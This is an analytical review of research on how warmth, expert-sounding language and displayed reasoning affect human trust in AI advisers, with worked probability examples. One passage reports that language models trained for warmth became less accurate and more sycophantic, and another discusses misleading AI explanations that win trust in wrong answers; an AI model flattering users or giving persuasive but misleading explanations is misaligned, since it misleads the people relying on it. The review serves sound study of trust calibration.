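This argument extends Lee and See's model, in particular by assigning social cues, domain language and reasoning explanations to the three routes. Lee and See come closest to the third premise when they say that making information available is not enough for appropriate trust, and that designers must present it in a way that fits how people form trust.

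Dividing trust into affective, analogical and analytic routes is a plausible way to organize the evidence, but Lee and See cite no experiment that tests three routes against two. They mention neurological evidence for separate affective and analytic pathways, but none for a separate analogical one. The routes also influence one another, so it is hard to attribute a change in trust to just one. The distinction is arguably still useful because trust goes wrong differently on each route, and a false category needs a different remedy from a mistake in reasoning.

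Assigning each kind of explanation to one route is harder to defend, because a single message can work in several ways. Liu and colleagues give the example of advice to take less insulin before drinking alcohol, rewritten in the style of a supportive nurse. The rewrite combines expertise with empathy, so it could appeal to both resemblance and feeling. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) allows for this overlap by judging separately whether logos, ethos and pathos are each present in an argument.

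An explanation may also produce trust in a way its designer did not intend. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which people rated an AI agent as more intelligent when its explanations contained numbers, even if they did not clearly understand them. People took the numbers as a sign of competence rather than as information to analyze. Liao and Sundar describe an "explainability heuristic", in which people assume that a system able to explain itself must be capable, without examining the explanation's content.

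Reasoning explanations can affect feelings as well. In another study that Liu and colleagues review, people identifying animals felt more surprise and trust when the AI's explanations used examples than when they used features or rules. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot with a neutral tone seemed warmer when it explained its points with terms and analogies from the participant's field. This version also explicitly mentioned the participant's background, so the personal reference may have produced the warmth.

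The effect of one feature on trust can depend on another. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026) studied older adults' views of explanations from conversational assistants. In emergency alerts, changing the source of information in an explanation raised trust if the assistant's personality was low in extraversion or agreeableness, but not if it was high in either. The overall interaction was only narrowly significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.046).

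The effect of technical language also depends on the reader. A kidney specialist who sees "eGFR 28, ↓ renal clearance" can analyze whether the number supports the dose, while a patient may notice only that it sounds medical and judge the explanation by that resemblance.

The word "mainly" in the second premise allows for some overlap, so researchers need to check how each explanation produced trust. They can do this by asking people to predict what the system will do in new cases. If a reasoning explanation raises trust without improving these predictions, the added trust probably did not come from a better understanding of the system.

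### When a cue can calibrate trust

Under the third premise, a suitable route makes trust match the system's capability. It can do this for individual outputs only if the information differs between right and wrong ones.

Suppose 80% of the aid's outputs are right. A cue, such as a note that the laboratory value is recent, appears with 90% of the right outputs and 30% of the wrong ones. A warm tone appears with 90% of both. Of 100 outputs, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, which gives these numbers:

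| What the user sees | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note present | 72 | 6 | 92% |
| Note absent | 8 | 14 | 36% |
| Warm tone present | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Warm tone absent | 8 | 2 | 80% |

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, leads to the same result:

P(right | cue) = P(cue | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(cue | right) × P(right) + P(cue | wrong) × P(wrong)]

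When the note is present, the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.72 ÷ 0.78, or about 92%. When the note is missing, it is 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.08 ÷ 0.22, or about 36%. When the tone is warm, it is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.18), the same 80% the user started with.

The rule is easier to understand using odds. The odds that an output is right start at 4 to 1. The note is three times as common with right outputs as with wrong ones, so seeing it multiplies the odds by 3, to 12 to 1. The warm tone is equally common with both, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A cue can help people tell right outputs from wrong ones only if it is more common with one than with the other.

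If a clinician treats the warm tone and the note as equally informative, she will be 92% confident in outputs that are right 80% of the time. Her trust has risen by a route well suited to social cues, but it is now further from the aid's capability, so the premise is false as stated.

An informative cue raises trust in some outputs and lowers it in others. A user who weighs the note correctly will be 92% confident in 78 outputs and 36% confident in the other 22, so their average confidence is still 80%.

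A display of reasoning has to meet the same condition. The dosing aid shows its rule in the same format whether the laboratory value is current or a week old, so the format does not indicate correctness. The informative cue is the conflict between the displayed value and this morning's result, and only a clinician who has seen that result can notice it. Whether a cue is informative therefore depends partly on what the user already knows.

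Citations can fail this condition too. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the claims. The presence of citations is useful evidence of correctness only if they accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. Checking a claim against its source gives a user better evidence than just seeing that a source exists.

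Some cues vary between systems but are the same for every output of one system. They can improve the resolution of trust across systems without improving discrimination within a system. For example, if regulators certify only accurate dosing aids, a certificate can help a hospital choose between two products. But the certificate appears beside every recommendation from the certified aid, so it cannot help a clinician find the wrong ones.

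Liao and Sundar set three conditions for what they call a warranted cue:

- The system's creator uses it truthfully.
- It reflects something that makes the system trustworthy.
- It leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust.

They recommend that the industry prefer cues that are expensive to produce, such as a record of independent audits. The idea comes from theories of animal and human signalling, in which a signal is more reliable if those who lack the quality it indicates would find it too hard to fake. A friendly sentence is about as easy to print beside a wrong dose as beside a right one. They acknowledge that expensive cues could put small companies at a disadvantage.

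An informative cue is still no use if people miss or misread it. A weaker version of the third premise may therefore still hold, namely that a suitable presentation can help people use information that does vary with correctness. Lee and See cite an experiment in which the brightness of a display showed how reliable each source of information was. Participants could use the brightness alone to give more weight to the reliable sources, without analysing how each source worked.

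### The missing comparison of all three

No published experiment appears to have tested the matching argument directly. A direct test would vary social cues, domain language and displayed reasoning separately, while keeping the mixture of right and wrong recommendations the same.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a study of misleading AI explanations with more than 200 participants, comes closest to testing Lee and See's routes, although it was not designed to. It varied the type of reasoning, the type of evidence, the tone and the visual presentation, but not domain language as a separate factor. Participants reported nearly the same trust in wrong answers with misleading explanations as in correct answers with ordinary ones. Because the two sets of answers came with different kinds of explanation, this comparison can't show how well any one style helps people tell right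 answers from wrong ones. Mismatched styles sharply reduced trust, which suggests that the features do not act independently.

Yazan and colleagues varied two of the three features separately. Their chatbot used a warm or neutral tone and presented the same arguments with or without terms from the participant's own field. Neither feature had a detectable effect on competent or emotional trust. However, the terms did not come from flood engineering, so the experiment did not test the effect of sounding like an expert on the subject. The budget question also had no correct answer, so the experiment could not measure whether trust was calibrated.

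## Social cues and trust based on feeling

Yazan and colleagues gave their chatbot a warm tone and detected no change in either competent or emotional trust. Other researchers got different results by changing the user's mood or the system's manners, wording or apparent personality. All of these except mood are social cues, which are features of wording, voice or appearance that people associate with humans. All four could affect trust through feeling, but not necessarily the same feeling.

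### Mood, liking, warmth and empathy

Mood is how a person feels in general. A clinician who has slept well may arrive at work cheerful and judge the dosing aid more favourably as a result. The aid did not cause her mood, so any trust her mood adds will match the aid's capability only by luck.

Liking is an attitude towards the system itself. It can come from pleasant messages or an attractive screen. It can also come from a long run of good results, and then it is partly well founded. Liking may also affect use without affecting trust, since people sometimes keep using a program they enjoy while doubting its accuracy.

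Perceived warmth is a judgement that the system is friendly and means well. Psychologists who study how people judge one another often contrast it with competence, the apparent ability to achieve one's goals. Of Lee and See's three bases of trust, warmth is most relevant to purpose, because users who think a system is on their side may assume that its designers built it to serve them. Even if they are right, the system can still give incorrect advice, such as the wrong dose of a drug.

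Perceived empathy is the impression that the system understands or shares the user's feelings. Cognitive empathy means working out what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy means feeling it with them. If the aid seems to understand that a clinician is worried about her patient's kidneys, she has some reason to expect relevant advice, but the impression that it shares her worry gives her no such reason.

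### How mood and liking affect reliance

Stephanie Merritt tested the effects of mood and liking in *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions* (2011). Her participants watched video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then screened X-ray images with help from a fictitious automated system. At five points in the task, she measured their trust in the system, their liking for it and their reliance on it. She also asked them to estimate the system's accuracy and their own.

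Happiness raised both trust and liking throughout the task. The clips had nothing to do with the screening system, so a feeling unrelated to a system's capability can evidently change how much people trust it.

Early in the task, only liking significantly predicted reliance. Later, trust predicted it. People may at first have gone by whether they liked the system, because they had little evidence about it, then formed a more settled attitude as they saw more of its results. If so, a pleasant manner would influence new users most, because they have no record of the system's performance to check it against.

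The evidence for liking is weaker than the evidence for mood, because Merritt did not assign people to like or dislike the system. Her analysis controlled for people's general tendency to trust machines, but some other difference between participants could have affected both liking and reliance. Neither of the accuracy judgements directly predicted reliance at any point, but believing that the system was accurate could still have increased reliance by increasing trust.

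### Politeness and interruptions

An automated system's etiquette includes when it speaks as well as what it says. In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (2004), Parasuraman and Miller asked people in a flight simulation to diagnose engine faults with advice from an automated aid while they kept up other tasks. The aid with good etiquette was patient and did not interrupt, while the aid with poor etiquette interrupted people and urged them to take the next step before they had finished the current one. The researchers also varied whether the aid's advice was right 60% or 80% of the time.

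Good etiquette raised trust and improved diagnosis at both levels of reliability. People diagnosed faults almost as well with the polite but less reliable aid as with the rude but more reliable one.

These results can support opposite conclusions about calibration. Good manners increased trust in the 60% aid without improving its advice, so some of that trust was unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. But people made better diagnoses with a polite aid, so bad manners had apparently kept them from fully using the advice. Overall diagnostic performance does not measure whether they became better at telling right advice from wrong. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of courteous wording, because the two versions of the aid differed in when they gave advice as well.

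### Reassurance from a self-driving car

Passengers in a self-driving car depend on decisions that they often cannot check, and some find this frightening. *Understanding User Needs in Automated Vehicle Explanations* (2025) reports interviews with 17 US drivers who had watched videos of automated driving. Two of the drivers heard no explanations, and both felt anxious or unsafe even though the car in their videos worked correctly. One compared the experience to being kidnapped.

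Some participants asked for social cues. Ten of the 17 discussed the car's voice. They consistently preferred one that sounded natural and conversational, and many associated a human-like voice with greater trust. However, all five drivers who heard both what the car was doing and why were positive about the explanations, even though these were as terse as "Severe accident ahead. Rerouting." Information alone may therefore relieve much of the anxiety, but the groups were far too small to measure how much.

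A larger experiment compared reassurance and information more directly. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, showed 270 people simulated videos of a self-driving car, filmed from a first-person viewpoint. Each participant saw one scenario, in which the car followed another vehicle, changed lanes or braked in an emergency. They watched it with three different messages, each both spoken and written:

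- The "no explanation" message gave only the car's status or decision.
- The rational explanation described what the car was doing and why, in neutral language.
- The affective explanation gave the same information as the rational one, with added soothing and empathic phrases.

Because the two explanations had the same content, any difference in their effects should come from the emotional wording. On five-point scales, the rational explanation reduced perceived risk by 0.25 points compared with no explanation, and the affective one reduced it by 0.34. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.387). But the affective explanation improved people's emotional experience by 0.18 points more than the rational one (p = 0.032).

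Trust also differed between the three messages, and Jin and colleagues conclude that both kinds of explanation raised it. They say affective explanations outperformed the other styles on several measures, which is true compared with no explanation, but the only advantage they report over rational explanations is in emotional experience. The soothing phrases made people feel better but did not demonstrably increase trust more than the same information in neutral words. None of the messages changed how willing people were to use such a car.

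Oddly, people were about as satisfied with the "explanation" when the car gave no reason as when it gave one (p = 0.761). They were more satisfied in the emergency-braking and lane-changing scenarios than when the car was just following another vehicle. The evidence for this difference between scenarios is weaker than it looks, because the analysis treated each person's three ratings as if they came from three different people.

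*Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) found that drivers trusted an automated vehicle more when it explained an action before taking it. An experimenter who compares a reassuring warning with a neutral report given afterwards could therefore mistake an effect of timing for an effect of tone.

Research on vehicle explanations has also been slow to distinguish trust based on feeling from trust based on judgements of ability. *From the Head or the Heart?* (2021), a plan for an experiment, argues that earlier research had not considered whether an explanation's effect depends on the type of trust. *Understanding Explanation Content for Cognitive and Affective Trust in Automated Vehicles* (2025) makes the same distinction and asks which kinds of explanation could persuade reluctant users to hand over control.

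Comfort is a useful guide only if it falls when something is wrong. *What Did My Car Say?*, a study in Kaufman's dissertation (2025), presented 232 participants with simulated drives in which the car's explanations sometimes contained errors. The errors made participants less comfortable relying on the car and lowered their ratings of its driving, although it drove the same way whether its explanation was right or wrong.

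This is partly encouraging, because people's comfort responded to a fault. It may also show low functional specificity, with doubts about the explanations spreading to the driving. But those doubts could have been reasonable, because a car that describes a hazard wrongly may also have perceived it wrongly, and its next mistake could be in steering. Whether the loss of trust in the driving was justified depends on how often the two kinds of error occur together.

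### Supportive advice when the stakes are high

Warm feelings may affect behaviour less when a mistake would have serious consequences. In the thesis *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su (2026) tested this with advice on cybersecurity and public health. Su varied whether the AI's style was supportive or precise and whether the risk seemed high or low.

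Supportive language increased affective trust. But in both subject areas, cognitive trust, which rests on competence, reliability and professionalism, was the strongest predictor of whether people followed the advice. Affective trust predicted this only when the risk was low. Yazan and colleagues similarly found that competent trust predicted people's decisions and emotional trust did not.

If people discount warmth when the stakes are high, friendliness is less likely to mislead them where it could do the most harm. However, Su assigned the communication style and the level of risk but not the amount of trust, so the link between trust and adherence is a correlation. People who were already inclined to follow the advice may have rated the AI as more competent. Su also did not vary whether the advice was right.

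### Warmth against competence in chatbots

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of warmth and competence within one experiment. The researchers used written instructions to make a chatbot, based on Google's Gemini 2.0, show minimal, medium or maximal levels of two traits. For 58 participants the traits were warmth and competence, and for another 57 they were cognitive and affective empathy. Each participant sent the chatbot questions on one topic, such as biology or relationship advice, and experienced all nine combinations of levels. After every two exchanges, participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales, including one question about trust.

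The table shows how much ratings rose when the instructions changed a trait from minimal to maximal. The middle column shows how much people noticed the intended change.

| Trait in the instructions | Rise in the rating of that trait | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.97 | 2.31 |
| Warmth | 2.83 | 0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | 0.90 | None detected |

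People noticed the changes in competence and warmth about equally, so the effects of the two traits can be compared fairly. Competence raised trust nearly four times as much as warmth did. Almost all of warmth's effect came from raising it from minimal to medium, and raising it further to maximal made no detectable difference. Ordinary courtesy may therefore be enough to produce most of the trust that friendliness can add.

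The result for affective empathy is harder to interpret because the instructions raised people's sense that the chatbot shared their feelings by only 0.90 points, less than a third of the change in perceived warmth. A stronger impression of shared feeling might have affected trust. But affective empathy was strong enough to make the chatbot seem more human-like and closer to the user.

Instructing the chatbot to show cognitive empathy raised trust by half a point, but the gain may not have come from empathy. People rated the chatbot only 0.31 points higher for taking their perspective, which was the intended change, and 0.80 points higher for competence. The chatbot was instructed to understand the user's point of view to help them achieve their goals, and an answer that does this well is likely to look more competent.

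The labels "warmth" and "competence" also need caution. The instructions described warmth as including trustworthiness and sincerity as well as friendliness, and competence as including confidence as well as skill. Kadambi and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the answers. People may have trusted the "competent" chatbot more because its answers were better, or because it sounded surer of them. If the answers were better, the extra trust was at least partly warranted.

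The most useful result for calibration may be that warmth and competence did not detectably interact in their effects on trust (p = 0.900). Warmth seemed to add about the same amount of trust whether or not the chatbot acted competent. If that holds for real differences in capability, warmth raises trust in good and bad systems alike and does not help people tell them apart. However, an experiment with 58 people could have missed a modest interaction.

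### Human-like faces, names and conversation

*Let Me Explain What I Did or What I Would Have Done* (2024) describes a trend of designers combining social cues, such as natural language and social roles, to make technologies seem more human. Anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to non-human things, could increase affective trust by making a system seem caring. It could also increase cognitive trust if people expect a human-like assistant to have human skills.

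*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) reviews several earlier studies of human-like design, whose findings are mixed. Morana and colleagues found that people trusted investment chatbots more when the chatbots were more human-like. But when Kim and McGill put human eyes on gambling machines, people who felt powerless saw more risk in them, while people who felt powerful saw less.

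Reani and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 1,256 people and a simulated financial adviser. The adviser had either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a code such as "bot#156", and a friendly or machine-like communication style. Every participant asked for advice on investing savings, received a recommendation with reasons, and rated the adviser and the risk of following its advice.

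None of these features, alone or in combination, had a significant effect on cognitive or affective trust. They also changed perceived human-likeness very little. Friendly communication raised it by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, the photograph by 0.20 and the human name hardly at all. Differences between the eight designs accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in perceived human-likeness.

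But people who saw the adviser as more human did trust it more. Perceived human-likeness had a correlation of 0.59 with affective trust and 0.39 with cognitive trust. Reani and colleagues infer that human-like design affects trust indirectly, by changing how human the system seems. They argue that this impression matters more than the design itself because two people can differ in how human they find the same screen.

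This inference is open to doubt. Participants were randomly assigned to a design, but not to an impression of how human the adviser was, and they rated that impression and their trust together after the conversation. People who already trusted the adviser may have described it as more human, or a general tendency to give high ratings may have raised both scores.

Even if perceived human-likeness does cause trust, friendly communication would have raised trust only slightly by this route. In Reani and colleagues' simplest models, each extra point of perceived human-likeness is associated with 0.40 points more affective trust and 0.22 more cognitive trust. Friendly communication added 0.29 points of human-likeness, so it would have added about 0.12 points of affective trust (0.29 × 0.40) and 0.06 of cognitive trust (0.29 × 0.22). Effects this small are easy to miss even with more than a thousand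 participants.

The results for risk are also less clear than the paper's summary, in which anthropomorphism indirectly reduces perceived risk through both kinds of trust. People with more cognitive trust saw less risk in the investment. But affective trust was associated with slightly more perceived risk in one analysis and had no clear effect in another. Overall, people who found the adviser more human saw very slightly more risk (a correlation of 0.10). Reani and colleagues suggest that emotional language may seem out of place in finance or remind people of a sales pitch.

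Perceived human-likeness was less strongly associated with trust among people who rated their knowledge of finance as high. In this group, each extra point of perceived human-likeness was associated with about 0.17 points more cognitive trust, compared with about 0.25 among those who rated their knowledge as low. If human-likeness does cause trust, it has more influence on people who are less able to judge the advice. But participants rated their own knowledge, so the difference could reflect confidence more than expertise.

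### Admitting bias and being honest about ability

A social message can also indicate where a system is likely to fail. Mehrotra, Jorge and colleagues tested such messages in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (2024), in which 160 people estimated the calories in plates of food with help from an AI agent. The agent's explanations expressed integrity in different ways. Some gave an honest account of its capability, others described how it reached its decision, and others disclosed possible bias in its data or algorithms.

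The researchers compared participants' trust with the agent's actual trustworthiness rather than assuming that more trust was better. Trust was appropriate more often among participants who read about possible bias than among those who received the honesty or transparency explanations. However, the honesty explanations did more to build participants' reported trust and to restore it after it fell.

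One possible reason is that a statement about bias helps people identify which outputs to doubt. Suppose the agent says that its training data contained few South Asian dishes. A user can then rely on its estimate for a cheese sandwich and check its estimate for a biryani. A statement that the agent is doing its best and sometimes makes mistakes applies to both estimates. It may be true, and may make the agent seem decent, but it doesn't help the user decide which estimate to check.

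The higher rate of appropriate trust may have another cause. If people had been trusting the agent too much, warnings about bias could have raised the rate by making them more cautious about every estimate. The explanations differed in content as well as in the virtue they expressed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a sincere or friendly tone.

Social cues and information can overlap. An admission of possible bias can create a social impression of fairness while also giving the user facts to reason with. A dosing aid could do both with the message, "I may be wrong about the patient's kidneys, because this result is a week old." The age of the result would help a clinician notice a fault in the advice, and the friendly phrasing might make the clinician more willing to read the message.

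### What social cues can do for calibration

The best argument for social cues is that people sometimes reject good systems because of how they feel about them. The drivers who were frightened by a properly working car trusted it less than its performance warranted, and people in Parasuraman and Miller's experiment used the same advice less well when the aid gave it rudely than when it was polite. If unease or irritation keeps trust below the system's capability, reducing that feeling can improve calibration, even without adding information about individual outputs.

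How much this helps depends on the system's accuracy and on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a warm message makes users accept 10 percentage points more of an aid's right recommendations and 10 points more of its wrong ones. Suppose also that accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For every 100 recommendations, the effects would be:

| Aid's accuracy | Extra right recommendations accepted | Extra wrong recommendations accepted | Net benefit, in units of one wrongly rejected recommendation |
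|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 − 5 = +4.5 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 8 − 20 = −12 |

The message helps only if the aid is right more than about 91% of the time, because above that point it is right more than ten times as often as it is wrong. The designer who writes the message therefore needs to know the aid's accuracy and reconsider the message if the aid moves to a hospital where it performs worse.

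Social cues might also help people notice warnings. Users who find a system irritating may dismiss its alerts along with its other output, and in Lee and See's account, emotion helps draw attention to changes. A worried tone that appears only when the aid's data are old or its confidence is low would be both noticeable and informative. In the experiments described here, though, the social style was generally fixed for the system or the message and did not signal that an output was more likely to be wrong.

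The main problem with relying on social cues is that a system's style can stay the same however well it performs. In the experiments, happy moods, polite aids and friendly chatbots all increased trust, although the systems were no more capable. New users may be especially susceptible if Merritt's results for liking apply more widely. People who know little about the subject may be too, if the correlations in Reani and colleagues' study are causal.

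Warmth may even go with lower accuracy. Kadambi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report that language models became less reliable after training for warmth and empathy, and also more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear). A developer who makes a model friendlier could therefore make it less accurate while increasing users' trust in it. A careful user who knew this would treat unusual warmth as a mild reason for doubt.

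Few of these experiments can show whether social cues improve calibration, because few varied whether the system was right. Parasuraman and Miller varied the reliability of the advice, and Kaufman's study varied the correctness of the explanations but kept the driving the same. The integrity experiment compared trust with the agent's actual trustworthiness. The studies by Jin, Su and Reani and their colleagues measured how people responded to different styles without varying correctness. Kadambi and colleagues varied how competent the chatbot acted but did not check its answers.

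Reani and colleagues propose using warmth more safely by allowing friendly language only beside a reason for the recommendation or a statement of its certainty. They also suggest giving more formal, evidence-based messages to knowledgeable users and more guidance to novices. They did not test either idea. A test would need to include wrong recommendations, because a friendly tone and a convincing but mistaken reason could both increase trust in them.

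## Domain language and trust based on resemblance to experts

Reani and colleagues suggest giving knowledgeable users more formal messages, which assumes that professional language helps people who understand it. The same language may sway people who don't understand it, because it resembles the way experts talk. Someone who sees "renal clearance" on the dosing aid's screen may follow Lee and See's analogical route, classifying the aid as a medical expert and giving it the trust that medical experts usually get.

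### Why the inference is sounder for people than for software

It is often sensible to infer that a person who talks like an expert is one. Most people who can correctly use the vocabulary of kidney medicine learned it while training to treat kidneys. Licensing bodies keep out many who failed to learn, and a doctor who gives bad enough advice can lose her licence. Lee and See call this kind of trust institutional. It depends on contracts, formal rules and legal recourse, which make it safer to rely on a stranger.

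A program can print the words without having any of this. The dosing aid's programmer typed "↓ renal clearance" once, and the aid now prints it whenever the recorded eGFR is below 30. A language model learns medical vocabulary from its training text and can write equally fluently about a right dose and a wrong one.

Suppose that 20% of the people who answer medical questions on a website are competent, and that 90% of the competent people and 5% of the others use technical terms fluently. A fluent answer then has about an 82% chance of coming from a competent person (0.18 ÷ 0.22). Now suppose that chatbots write the answers, that 20% of them are competent, and that 90% of them are fluent whether or not they are competent. A fluent answer then has only a 20% chance of coming from a competent chatbot, the same as for any other answer.

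Vocabulary provides some evidence about software. A program that misuses medical terms deserves suspicion, and developers who worked with kidney specialists are more likely to have chosen the right ones. Institutions can also vouch for a program, as when a hospital tests it before use. The evidence is then the test, since an untested program can print the same words.

### Expert wording, checkable content and analogies

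An explanation can sound expert, give an expert something to check, or compare its subject with something familiar. People often confuse these features, but each can occur without the others, as some alternative messages from the dosing aid show:

| Message | Technical wording? | Value to check? | Analogy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pharmacokinetic assessment indicates dose attenuation secondary to renal insufficiency." | Yes | No | No |
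| "eGFR 28, ↓ renal clearance. Rec 50% dose." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The kidney test result on file is 28. Below 30, this program halves the dose." | No | Yes | No |
| "Weak kidneys are like a slow drain. If you pour in the usual amount, the sink fills up." | No | No | Yes |

A kidney specialist who has seen this morning's result can find the aid's mistake from the shorthand, but nobody could find it from the message about "dose attenuation", even though that message sounds the most expert.

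The patient might also know about the new result if a nurse told her that her kidney test went up to 61. She could then catch the error from the plain message, but probably not from the shorthand if she doesn't know what "eGFR" means. The professional wording might just make her more confident in the faulty advice.

Explaining by analogy differs from the analogical route to trust. The slow-drain analogy helps the patient understand why weak kidneys call for a smaller dose, whereas on the analogical route she compares the aid itself with a doctor or pharmacist. The drain analogy also can't reveal the error in this case, because it fits any patient with weak kidneys and leaves out that hers have recovered.

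### How technical wording affects laypeople

In *How Experts' Use of Medical Technical Jargon in Different Types of Online Health Forums*, Zimmermann and Jucks (2018) varied technical wording while keeping the information the same. They asked 98 laypeople, nearly all current or former university students, to read ten forum posts about nutrition myths, all presented as written by experts. Five posts used Greek and Latin terms and five used everyday German equivalents, a difference like that between "antihypertensive" and "blood pressure-lowering" in English. They told some participants that the forum was for medical professionals and others that it was for the public.

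Technical wording considerably increased trust in the experts' competence. It also reduced trust in their honesty and good intentions, though by less. The technical and plain posts gave the same information, so the wording was not a good reason to judge the writers more competent.

Participants also found the information more credible when the wording suited the forum's audience, with technical posts for professionals and plain ones for the public. The evidence for this is weak because the reported p-value of 0.04 matches a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The posts also came from supposed human experts, and people may judge the same terms differently when a machine uses them.

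Plain wording can improve understanding without making people more willing to use a system. In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026), 966 online workers read about trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer that keep data and code away from the rest of it. The 12 explanations differed in their opening sentence, their use of technical language and whether they named a specific threat. People understood the technology best from non-technical explanations that named a threat, but even these had little effect on people's willingness to use devices with the technology.

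That result may disappoint a company that wants customers, but it doesn't necessarily indicate poor calibration, since a person can understand what a security technology does and still have good reasons to withhold their data. McCall and colleagues note that such environments cannot address every privacy concern. They also found that people usually answered questions correctly when the text stated the answer, but struggled when they had to infer it. A plain explanation may therefore need to state important limits explicitly, since readers may not infer them from a description of how the system works.

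### Calling a system a specialist

A designer can also give the system a specialist's title without changing its wording. Lee and See describe research by Nass and Moon in which people thought a television set that showed only news had better content than one that showed all kinds of programmes.

A similar label had no overall benefit for an AI health adviser. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults advice about eating eggs, chest discomfort and freezing eggs for later pregnancy. Each participant read that all the advice came from a licensed human nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT, which the researchers described as not built for clinical use. The table gives average ratings, with advice credibility taken from the first two topics:

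| Stated source | Credibility of the advice (out of 5) | Competence of the source (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed human nurse | 3.53 | 5.60 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 4.82 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 4.88 |

The human nurse did better than both AI sources, while the small differences between the "AI nurse" and ChatGPT could easily be due to chance. The researchers removed anyone who could not say where the advice came from, so the remaining participants had not overlooked the label. Perhaps they understood that the "AI nurse" had no licence. Landrum and colleagues suggest other reasons, including that ChatGPT's fame may have made up for its lack of specialization, and that nobody saw the two AI sources side by side. Lee and See warn that category judgments develop through long experience with people and procedures, so laboratory results may not carry over to a hospital where staff use the same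 system every day.

Whether the advice matched common sense affected its credibility about as much as its source did. For diet and chest discomfort, some participants read advice that most people would expect, and others read advice that was surprising but accurate, such as treating chest discomfort as acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated the surprising advice less credible by 0.20 points for diet and 0.48 points for chest discomfort. The source's title did not detectably change this effect. Laypeople may therefore reject sound advice that conflicts with their expectations, even from a licensed nurse, particularly when the stakes are high.

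### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Professional terms can signal expertise, but they can also identify something in the case that a specialist can check. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters for skin images. Suppose an AI system diagnoses melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and highlights the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will probably assume that the AI used it, but the AI may have responded to a ruler or a surgical pen mark in the same area. If the system also names the feature, the dermatologist can look for it and disagree if it isn't there.

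Researchers built a system that names the features dermatologists use to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. With this system, dermatologists reported more confidence in their diagnoses and more trust in the system than with one that gave only a diagnosis. These ratings alone cannot show whether the dermatologists trusted the system because they had checked its reasons or because it sounded like another dermatologist.

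In a later experiment, described in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with AI predictions alone, then again with explanations added. The explanations named features and showed where they were. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for melanomas and for harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

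This modest gain has several possible causes. The explanations always came second, so seeing the same images again may have helped. They also added information as well as professional wording, and the experiment had no version that described the same features in lay terms. The overall gain also does not show how often the dermatologists rejected wrong predictions. The researchers tracked eye movements and found that the dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system, which suggests extra mental effort. They may have been checking their disagreements, but confusion could produce the same pattern.

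### Analogies for people who lack the vocabulary

Laypeople often can't use a named feature in this way because they don't know what it implies. An analogy might help. *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 280 people, most of whom said they knew nothing about skin cancer. Participants judged whether 14 skin lesions were cancerous or benign, saw an AI system's advice, and then decided again. The AI was right about ten of the lesions (71%).

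The system's explanations mentioned features such as irregular streaks. Because "irregular" already hints at something bad, the researchers gave the features neutral names such as "Streaks - type 1", which meant nothing to participants until someone explained them. The researchers split participants into five groups, which saw different explanations. The last two columns show relative AI reliance (switching from a wrong first decision to follow correct advice) and relative self-reliance (keeping a correct first decision despite wrong advice).

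| Group | Example of an explanation | Switched to right advice | Kept right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | None | 53% | 32% |
| Feature name | Absence of Streaks - type 1 is strong evidence. | 49% | 48% |
| Plain meaning | Streaks - type 1 is definitely a sign of malignancy, so its absence suggests the lesion is benign. | 70% | 35% |
| Plain meaning and analogy | The same, with the comment that a beak is likewise a definite sign of a bird. | 54% | 39% |
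| Analogy on request | The plain meaning, with a button that shows the analogy. | 58% | 43% |

Stating what each feature indicated made people more likely to switch to correct advice, raising the rate to 70%, but feature names alone did not. The evidence that this wording also made people more vulnerable to wrong advice is much weaker. He and colleagues conclude that it encouraged over-reliance, because people who saw it kept only 35% of their correct decisions when the advice was wrong, compared with 48% for people who saw only feature names. But the group with no explanation kept just 32%, and the differences between the five groups on this measure could be due to chance (p = 0.187).

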